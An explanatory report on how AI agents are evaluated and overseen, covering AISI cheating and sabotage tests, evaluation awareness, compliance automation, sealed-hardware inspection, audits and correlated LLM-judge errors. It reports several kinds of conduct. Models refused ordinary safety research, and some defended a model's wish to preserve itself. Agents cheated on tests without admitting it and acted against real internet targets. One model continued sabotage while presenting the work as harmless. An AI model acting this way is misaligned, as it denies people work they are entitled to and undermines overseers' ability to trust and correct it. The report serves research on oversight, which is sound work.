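Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest that evaluators include more transcripts from rare categories, cases where the software had low confidence, and cases it didn't flag. The people who label them should ideally not know the software's results. Such a sample is better for finding weaknesses than a simple random one, but evaluators have to correct for the uneven sampling if they want an overall error rate.

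Researchers at AISI, CAISI, the nonprofit evaluator METR and other organisations wrote the guide together. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains that the guide uses Inspect Scout, an open-source program that AISI built with Meridian Labs to search transcripts.

In its main example, agents did worse than expected on hacking challenges, and the researchers suspected that some were refusing to try. They first searched the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the agents often refused in other words. So they asked an LLM to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. The LLM sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, until the researchers rewrote its instructions.

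Dubois and colleagues warn that these tools can also report things that are not in the transcript. They recommend making the LLM cite the relevant passage so a person can check it quickly.

### Cheating in the UK institute's tests

In July 2026, AISI published a similar search of its own hacking tests, using a single LLM monitor to read each agent's actions and reasoning. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by trying it on cheating that people had already identified. That estimate is less reliable for new kinds of cheating than for familiar ones.

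Every model that AISI tested tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are much higher than CAISI's, but they include failed attempts to cheat and come from different tests and newer models. More capable models did not cheat more often.

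Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable way to find out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. An evaluator therefore needs a record of what the model did.

AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes results on what a model can do. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results. But evaluators often have little time for this checking before a model is released.

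An agent can also do harm before anyone reads its transcript. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the technical report, which lists 19 instances in 122 attempts and says that, as far as AISI knows, they caused no real-world harm. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to test the models' full capabilities.

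AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, but the behaviour had already been going on for days. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI now plans to monitor tests while they run, which AISI says would have revealed the behaviour.

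### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including research on making future models safe. A model could do this work badly on purpose to protect its own values or those of its successors. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for this behavior.

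The researchers built a simulated workplace on top of Petri, in which the target model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. The original Petri was often unconvincing because the auditor model invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. So the researchers intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to Anthropic's servers, and used them to recreate its tools and how it manages information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four targets.

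The researchers varied four features of each scenario:

- **The aim of the research.** It might be to make a model less likely to resist being shut down, or simply better at maths.
- **The task.** The target might have to write training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitoring system.
- **The model under study.** This was either the target itself or a different model.
- **Supervision.** The target worked either with a user or alone.

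The judge flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage. People reviewed some of these and found only false alarms. In most of them, the target had a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice. The study therefore confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models.

This also meant the researchers had no real examples to improve the judge with. They could see that it raised false alarms, but not how much subtle sabotage it would miss.

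Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do safety research. They sometimes said that a model's wish to preserve itself was legitimate, or that they should not help to train themselves without human approval. GPT-5 did not do this, and Opus 4.1 did it much less often. An open refusal is not sabotage, because the user can see it, but it ends the test early, so frequent refusals leave less evidence about whether a model would sabotage the work.

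The auditor partly caused some of the refusals. It was instructed to get the target to sabotage the task secretly, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound objectionable. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's maths into one about solving pupils' homework for them instead of teaching them. When the researchers removed the sabotage instruction from some of the ordinary research scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

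The models also refused real research work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help AISI's staff format the text of these scenarios because the research involved deception.

Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage research. A model might sabotage research only when it predicts with high confidence that nobody will notice, or in situations the study didn't test. It might also have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

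### How evaluators measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would in normal use.

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may recognize that it is being tested. The environment may be unrealistic, for example because a user writes strangely or a tool returns nonsense. The task may also be much more sensitive than the model's usual work. Evaluators can fix the environment, but they can't replace a sensitive task with an ordinary one if they want to know how the model handles sensitive work.

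The simplest measure is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. The early Opus 4.5 did this in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but AISI could read the Anthropic models' full reasoning and not GPT-5's, so this result may mainly reflect AISI's limited access.

This count also depends on how researchers treat retries, because Petri's auditor can return to an earlier message and try again. When the target mentions a test on the first attempt but not the second, the rate is 0% if researchers count only the last attempt, 100% if they count a mention in any attempt, and 50% if they take the average. Souly and colleagues recorded all three, and the percentages above are averages.

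A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. To see whether models could recognise one, the researchers showed them pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. One set paired transcripts of AISI staff using Claude Code for real work with transcripts of similar tasks in the simulated workplace. Most models scored below the 50% expected by chance and the best reached only 62%, so the simulation was quite convincing. But the models could usually identify simulated transcripts of sabotage scenarios, often because the situation was so sensitive.

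Souly and colleagues argue that a test may still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested. If a company gave the model the same sensitive work in real use, the model might suspect a test there too and behave just as well. This argument is reasonable only if real work is as sensitive as the test scenarios and contains no other clues that it is real.

### Making tests harder to recognise

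Anthropic tried to make Petri more realistic by rewriting the seed instructions with more concrete detail and adding a classifier that checks each message from the auditor before the target sees it. If a message seems implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it.

Together, the new instructions and the classifier reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned a test by a median of 47.3%. The instructions alone reduced it by 21.7%, and the classifier alone by 37.2%. A model that had mentioned a test in 20% of its transcripts would do so in about 10.5% after the median combined reduction. Anthropic expected unspoken suspicion to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

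To make the scenarios more natural, Anthropic hid the opportunities for bad behaviour among ordinary material and introduced them later. As a side effect, some models failed to notice them. This can make a model look safer than before only because the test has become less likely to tempt it.

### What newer models show

By April 2026, AISI had expanded its sabotage test to 297 scenarios and run it on four newer Anthropic models, including early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage, and people again attributed the judge's flags to errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 rarely refused to help. But when asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use.

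AISI also added a test of whether a model will continue sabotage it didn't start. Another model writes the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including its reasoning, and the target has to continue from there as if the earlier work were its own. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 0%.

In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning and its output did not match, for instance when it planned sabotage but presented the work as harmless. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why Mythos Preview was so different. A model may never face such a situation in normal use, although an agent could take over a task that had already gone wrong under another agent.

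These artificial cases could also help test the judge, since the researchers know where the sabotage is and can count how much of it the judge finds. How well the result applies to real cases would still depend on whether real sabotage looks like the artificial kind.

Simulations can still reveal bad behaviour in newer models. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software or a service that others rely on.

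### The EU AI Office's tender

The EU's AI Office has chosen to buy much of its testing capacity. In 2025 it prepared a €9.08 million tender in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots cover particular risks, and for these contractors will organise workshops, develop tests and monitor new developments. The sixth is for software and infrastructure to evaluate models, including agents, on many tests.

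The sixth lot could matter most for the AI Office's independence. With its own working software, the office could rerun a developer's test, change it and keep the transcripts, instead of building each test from scratch or relying on the developer's summary.

Several organisations have announced contracts or taken up work that matches the lots:

| Lot | Subject | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI |
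| 2 | Cyberattacks | Capgemini, Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, LNE |
| 3 | Loss of control | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead unclear |
| 5 | Risks to society | Technopolis Group |
| 6 | Software for evaluating agents | Unclear |

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) gives the most detail. Over three years, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, and its partners will analyse how AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They will also develop tests and try to get dangerous help from models. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026), published the same week in February, announced the work on risks to society.

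The cyberattack group came later. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reported its selection in November, three months after the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. Woollacott doesn't name the tender, but the work closely matches the second lot. Capgemini will develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments at the AI Office's request.

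These announcements describe planned work. It is unclear whether the AI Office has received any of the software yet, including the system for testing agents.

Spread evenly over six lots and three years, the budget would come to about €500,000 per lot per year, enough for a small team but not for a large testing programme. The contractors can save money by adapting free software such as Inspect and Petri. But AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a copy of the tender notice, also lists new evaluation tools that will be private to the Commission, so developers cannot train their models to pass those tests.

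### What a test can establish about a developer's claim

Automated tests are best at disproving claims. If a developer says its model never helps with a certain kind of attack, one transcript of the model helping is enough to disprove that. A person can read the transcript and repeat the test, so it doesn't matter much whether the AI auditor or AI judge is generally reliable. The developer can still argue that the situation was unrealistic, but it must then defend a narrower claim.

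Evaluators can also use tests to correct a developer's claim about its model's abilities. If a developer says that its model solves only 10% of a set of hacking tasks, the test transcripts may show that the model refused many of them. An evaluator can then ask for a version without those refusals and measure what it can do. If the developer reports a high score, the transcripts may show that the model found some of the solutions on the internet.

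A claim that a model is safe is much harder to confirm. AISI found no spontaneous sabotage in 297 scenarios. By the rule of three, this would suggest a sabotage rate below about 1% if the scenarios were a random sample of a company's real research tasks, the model had one attempt at each, and the judge missed nothing. But AISI chose the scenarios, the judge's miss rate is unknown, and the models could recognise the tests.

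Developers acknowledge this limit too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Testing a model also cannot establish what its developer did. A company may say that it ran certain tests before release, fixed the problems they revealed and told its board about the rest. An evaluator can test the released model to see whether a problem remains, but needs the company's records to find out when its staff knew about it.

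## Proposals to let AI check developers' claims and records

Suppose a developer says, "We tested this model for dangerous biological knowledge before release." A new test of the released model can't confirm this, so an examiner needs the developer's records:

| Part of the claim | Records that would support it | What software could check |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested" | Transcripts of the test and logs of computer use | Whether transcripts are missing, and whether the logs show a test of that size |
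| "this model" | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights | Whether the fingerprints match |
| "for dangerous biological knowledge" | The questions, the scoring rules and the model's settings | Whether the questions cover the dangerous steps, and whether misuse filters were off |
| "before release" | Dated results and minutes of the release decision | Whether the people who approved the release had the results |

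A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Ordinary software can compare fingerprints and dates, while an LLM is more useful for reading thousands of transcripts or working out from meeting minutes whether anyone discussed the results.

Even perfect records of this test would leave gaps. The developer may have run a second test, got a worse result and left it out. The claim would also be true if the model had failed the test and the developer had released it anyway.

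### Automated compliance

Preparing such evidence takes developers time and money. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI agents to take over much of this work. Agents could test a new model, write the legally required report, watch for safety incidents and notify the regulator. The two legal scholars generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both think cheaper compliance would reduce the trade-off between safety and innovation.

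Developers already use AI models to attack their new models and find weaknesses, and several companies sell software for compliance work. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. He predicts that the cost of the paperwork and analysis needed to comply with most regulations will fall almost to zero. His prediction excludes the cost of changing a product to meet a rule.

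O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain. Some tests need human experts, and AI can't shorten a six-month wait that a rule requires of a developer. Ohm accepts that a company can't fully automate a review by its board.

In the biology example, an agent could run the test, collect the transcripts and draft the report. This would make the claim easier to document but not much easier to trust, because the developer would still control the agent, the test and the report.

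O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that properly use an approved compliance tool. Regulators might inspect them less often, or presume they complied unless evidence shows otherwise. A law could even treat proper use of the tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. A company that gave the tool false or incomplete information would lose this protection. But someone would first have to detect the deception, and blocking lawsuits would remove legal discovery, one of the few ways outsiders can obtain a developer's files.

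### Rules that wait for the tools

O'Keefe and Frazier worry about rules that take effect before AI can make them cheap to follow. They propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a rule into force only when AI can largely automate compliance with it.

They illustrate the idea with an imaginary US law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover a model if training it took more than $10 million worth of computing and it would substantially help a beginner make a pathogen. That means raising the beginner's chance of success by 50%, or cutting the cost by 50%, compared with using the internet alone. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool existed that:

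- can tell whether the law covers a model, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives;
- is available to all affected companies on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- produces a clear summary for people to review.

The figures are only examples, but they show how demanding a trigger can be. Suppose the tool checks 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous. With error rates of 1%, it would probably flag all ten, along with about ten harmless ones. About half of its alarms would be false, so the human review would matter.

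It would be much harder to prove that the tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models. By the rule of three, it would have to identify about 300 dangerous models without missing any, and there may never be that many separate models known to be dangerous. Researchers could retrain a few models into many dangerous versions in a secure laboratory, but these would resemble one another and so provide weaker evidence than separate models. Unless the official accepted weaker evidence, the law against dangerous models could not take effect until many such models existed.

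In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) acknowledge that a trigger may bring a rule into force too late, but argue that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. This is plausible when compliance means filling in forms, but less so for their own example, because a model could help a beginner make a pathogen long before any tool could recognise such models with 99% accuracy. If a developer published the weights in the meantime, nobody could take them back.

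They also note that their draft does not require the Secretary of Commerce to make the finding, so an administration opposed to regulation could delay it. A legislature could instead have the law take effect when the tool is ready or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. That would weaken the protection against high costs, but a late start could do much more harm than an expensive test.

O'Keefe and Frazier point out that an approved tool could itself create a danger, because someone who wanted a model that can engineer pathogens could use the tool's verdicts in training to reward the model for becoming more dangerous.

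### Regulators' own agents

Regulators could use AI agents too. O'Keefe and Frazier quote *How Regulators Can Use AI* (2025), in which John Nay and Troy Paredes propose that a regulator's agent tell companies in advance whether a planned activity complies with the rules. Within minutes, the agent would approve the plan, ask for more information, refer the case to a person or explain what might need to change. Nay founded a company that sells AI for compliance work, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

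O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a company's compliance agent putting such questions to the regulator's agent. The regulator could design the system so that its staff never see the company's confidential information unless there is a dispute. That confidentiality might encourage a developer to ask early whether its planned biology test is good enough. But the answer would depend on how the developer described the test, and the developer could keep rewording the description until the agent approved it. Approval also wouldn't prove that the developer carried out the test as planned.

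It is also unclear how much a regulator should let such an agent decide. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for an answer in US administrative law, which deals with a similar problem. Congress delegates power to agencies that know more than it does, and courts must supervise them without fully understanding their work. The agencies may also drift from their original purpose or come under industry influence.

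Caputo draws several lessons:

- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, so people should give an AI a specific task and clear guidance.
- Congress must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. People may therefore need to keep the most serious decisions, such as how much risk is acceptable, or supervise them closely.
- Courts can check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, even if they can't judge the technical result. AI systems should have to meet similar requirements.
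- Agencies must usually let the public comment on proposed rules, and an AI that helps write rules should have to take comments into account.

In the biology example, an AI could propose the test score above which a model needs a more thorough examination. An official would accept or reject the proposal, and people would decide how much extra risk of a pathogen is tolerable. The Mills Review makes a similar distinction for the UK's financial regulator, whose AI agents could draft a demand for documents but not approve it.

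The requirement to give real reasons is the hardest to apply to AI. Caputo hopes that studying a model's internal workings and written reasoning will reveal more about its decisions than anyone can learn about an official's. But AISI found that models' written reasoning often left out their cheating, so a sensible explanation from an AI is weak evidence of how it reached its decision. Agencies also have reason to be careful because courts can overturn their decisions and Congress can cut their budgets. An AI has no comparable reason, so the official who relies on it has to remain responsible.

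Caputo describes his analysis as preliminary. It offers principles for deciding what to delegate, but it doesn't test whether an AI could do the work.

### How well LLMs judge compliance

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs can judge if an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. Developers rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had an LLM write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or monitors exams. They told it to make about a third of the systems compliant and to build a specific violation into each of the others. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act, such as those on risk management, training data or human oversight.

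Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three people rating each excerpt. Ten LLMs then rated the excerpts on the same scale, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

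Oᵢⱼ is the share of excerpts that the model scored *i* and the experts scored *j*. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often the model and the experts used each score. The weight wᵢⱼ is (i − j)², so a difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a kappa of 0.863. Its score was within one point of the experts' median for 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst, with a kappa of 0.624. It was too lenient, scoring 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but its scores matched the experts' less well overall.

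The experts often disagreed. Their agreement on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. In one case about credit scoring, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5 would match the median, which was treated as the correct score, even though one expert thought the system very probably broke the law. Gemini's higher figure therefore shows that it was good at predicting the median of three opinions, but not that it judges better than a lawyer.

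These models are more than a year old, and newer ones might do better. But the excerpts describe fictional systems, so even a higher score wouldn't measure whether an LLM can catch a false document. In the biology example, an LLM might correctly find that the developer's report describes an adequate test, even if the test never took place. The study also covers only the rules for high-risk systems, not the separate duties of frontier developers.

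*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five specialised assistants and three general-purpose systems on their knowledge of the law itself, using 110 questions about the AI Act. Given five relevant excerpts with each question, GPT-5.5 met every requirement for a correct answer 89% of the time. It did equally well when a simulated user suggested that its first answer might contain invented facts.

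Only two of the specialised assistants scored higher overall than all the general-purpose systems, and they were hardly more accurate, with 89% and 90% of their answers fully correct. Their advantage came mostly from briefer answers and more precise legal citations, which also counted towards the overall score. An official who used any of these systems would still get about one answer in ten with something missing or wrong.

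Some of the answers counted as errors are debatable. On two questions, almost every system answered "not necessarily" where the experts wanted a clear "no". The study used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before amendments that took effect in July, so an authority would need to keep its assistant up to date.

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, say that a program would need complete, up-to-date and verifiable information to monitor compliance continuously. They worry most that a program could wrongly declare a system compliant because nobody gave it the damaging facts. An LLM given only the flattering biology test, for example, could judge that test correctly and still be wrong about the developer. They offer a design for future research, not a working tool, and describe verifying information from outside sources as an unsolved problem.

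### Reading secret records inside sealed hardware

A developer may refuse to hand over its records because they contain trade secrets or information that could help someone build a weapon. Under confidential inspection, an AI model that both sides trust would read the records and give the examiner only an agreed kind of answer. Google researchers described the idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025). The model's inputs and outputs would be strictly limited, and it would retain nothing afterwards.

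The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted. Even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read that memory. The chip can also prove which program it is running by signing the program's digital fingerprint together with a random number that the other party has just chosen. The new number prevents anyone from passing off an old signature as a new one.

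Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a prototype from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK public research funder. An inspection works as follows:

1. The developer calculates a fingerprint for every file and signs the list.
2. The auditor, a program that uses an LLM, starts inside the sealed hardware. Its code is public, and both sides check that this is the code the chip is running.
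3. The examiner sends a question that has a true-or-false answer.
4. The auditor searches the developer's files and reads the relevant ones. It stops if a file doesn't match its fingerprint.
5. The examiner receives one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error.
6. Both sides keep signed evidence of the exchange. The auditor's reasoning goes into an encrypted report that only the developer can open, for example if the case goes to court.

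An examiner could ask whether the logs show a biology test completed before the release date on the model with a particular fingerprint. The examiner might then ask whether the misuse filters were off during the test and whether the minutes mention the result.

Limiting the answers also limits how much the examiner can learn. A choice among four answers carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so 40 questions reveal no more than 80 bits. Extracting a secret 256-bit encryption key would take at least 128 questions. But the limit applies to each session, so four sessions could reveal 320 bits. A developer would therefore also want to limit the total number of questions.

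Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The auditor checked five properties for each paper, such as whether the code implemented the system the paper described, and could tell the right code from the wrong code. This result is encouraging, but researchers who publish their code usually want others to understand it, while a developer might have something to hide. A developer's internal files would also be larger and messier.

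Sealed hardware can also protect tests of the model itself. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer supplies encrypted weights and the auditor supplies encrypted test questions and code. Neither has to show its material to the other, and the hardware releases one combined result. But the design could test only smaller, compressed versions of models.

Model size has since become less of an obstacle. The think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in sealed hardware and recorded its internal activity. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the protection made this work about a third slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the platform that Pour Demain used. The trial showed that the method is practical for a very large model, though GLM-5.1 has no secret weights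 to protect.

The nonprofit OpenMined has come closer to a real inspection. Its *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes an earlier design, in which an auditor writes code using fake data and asks the owner for permission to run it on the real data. OpenMined has since tested its software in sealed hardware with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

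### Whom both sides still have to trust

Both sides have to trust the company that makes the chip, because its signature is their proof that the right program is running. They also have to assume that nobody can learn the secrets indirectly, for example by measuring how long the hardware takes to answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) leaves such attacks out of its security analysis.

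Their experiments also show that sealing the hardware is not enough if the model can write freely, because its answers may reveal secrets. They trained a model not to repeat sensitive text and added a filter to rewrite any answers that still revealed secrets. Limiting the model to four fixed answers is simpler and safer, but then the examiner doesn't learn why the model answered "false".

Rowstron's auditor can use a small open-weight model inside the sealed hardware or send material to a stronger model elsewhere. The stronger model's provider sees some of the secret files, and that provider could be one of the developer's competitors. In the prototype, the developer chooses the outside model, but an examiner should not accept that arrangement in a real inspection.

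The biggest weakness is that the hardware can prove the auditor read certain files, but not that those files are accurate or complete. If the developer left out the second biology test before it made the list of fingerprints, every signature would be valid and the answer could still mislead. A developer could also hide instructions to the LLM in its files. Rowstron doesn't expect to prevent this. The signed evidence would preserve proof of the trick, but someone would have to suspect it and get the developer to open the files.

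Confidential inspection would therefore be most useful to examiners who otherwise couldn't see the records. AISI, which relies on developers' consent, might get answers about files that a company would never hand over. The European Commission can already demand the same access as a developer's own staff, so it would usually learn less from an inspection limited to four possible answers. Confidential inspection might still make sense for frequent routine checks, or for files so dangerous that the Commission would rather not hold them.

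### Frontier AI auditing

Human auditors can ask for records that a developer didn't offer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, each giving more confidence than the one before:

| Level | Typical length and access | What it could show about the biology claim | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
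|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and a few internal documents | Whether the model shows obvious dangerous knowledge; the auditors mostly take the developer's word about its own test | Achievable, with early pilots completed |
| 2: Moderate | Months; samples of test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Whether the test gives the same result when repeated, and whether the developer followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
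| 3: High | Several years; all models and any internal process | Whether the developer hid other major models or left out bad results, in most cases | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Whether the claim holds even if the developer is actively trying to deceive the auditors | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The dates for the two highest levels assume large investments in research.

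The second level is the lowest that would properly test the biology claim. Auditors would repeat some of the developer's tests, compare the tested model with the one in use, and read the records of the release decision. They would also ask staff how they actually make such decisions. A biologist might mention that the team ran out of time and skipped half the questions. An LLM couldn't learn this from the files if nobody had written it down. But auditors at this level still assume that the samples they see are representative and that the company isn't deliberately deceiving them.

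Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one model can give a wrong picture of the company. A developer may truthfully claim that it tested its public model thoroughly before release, but that claim would not cover a more capable, riskier model that its staff use and that it never plans to release. The developer might also have changed the public model's filters or tools since the test. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and treat their findings as out of date after a major change.

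At the higher levels, auditors would also track how the company uses its computers. If it had enough computing power for ten large training runs but could account for only eight, they would ask what happened to the rest. If the company refused access without a good reason, they could count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit might cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. For a model that just reached the $10 million threshold in O'Keefe and Frazier's imaginary law, a first-level audit would equal 3% to 6% of the computing bill. This far exceeds their $10,000 limit, and a limited audit couldn't promise 99% accuracy either. But the estimate suggests that some independent checking is already affordable,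 so lawmakers don't have to wait for a nearly perfect tool.

AI would have a supporting role in these audits. It could watch for changes to a model between visits, search logs, or summarise documents that are too sensitive to share directly. During a visit, human auditors could learn which records matter and which questions the developer would rather avoid. They could then have a model in sealed hardware check those records every week, and return in person if the results changed.

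## Why an AI examiner can miss what it is looking for

A model in sealed hardware could check a developer's records every week, but it might repeat the same mistake each time. Evaluators often add more models as a safeguard, as CAISI did in its search for cheating. This helps more when the models make different mistakes.

### When two reviewers miss the same problem

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the problems in a set of records. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same problem only 1% of the time (10% × 10%). But some problems may be hard for both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always miss the same problems, both will miss 5.5%:

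P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

If each reviewer misses 10% of problems, one reviewer would miss 100 out of 1,000. Adding a second reviewer would reduce that to 10 if their misses were independent, but only to 55 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

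similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. This is the same case as the two correlated reviewers above. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

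Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight models mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since a good judge resembles other good models. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

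One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for examiners, who will rely more on AI reviewers as models' mistakes become harder for people to find. The study used multiple-choice questions and could not show why this happened. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

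### How much a panel of judges adds

Statisticians can convert correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 2.6.

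When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been above 99.9%. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all cases, hardly better than the best single judge's 71.8%.

These figures may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many cases on which people disagreed and treated the majority human view as correct. But the effective number was also about two on RewardBench, which consists of pairs of answers, one of which is known to be better.

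Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs:

| Judges | Number | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models, including those three | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
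| The six frontier and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies and were each right about 92% of the time. But they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and combining their votes improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

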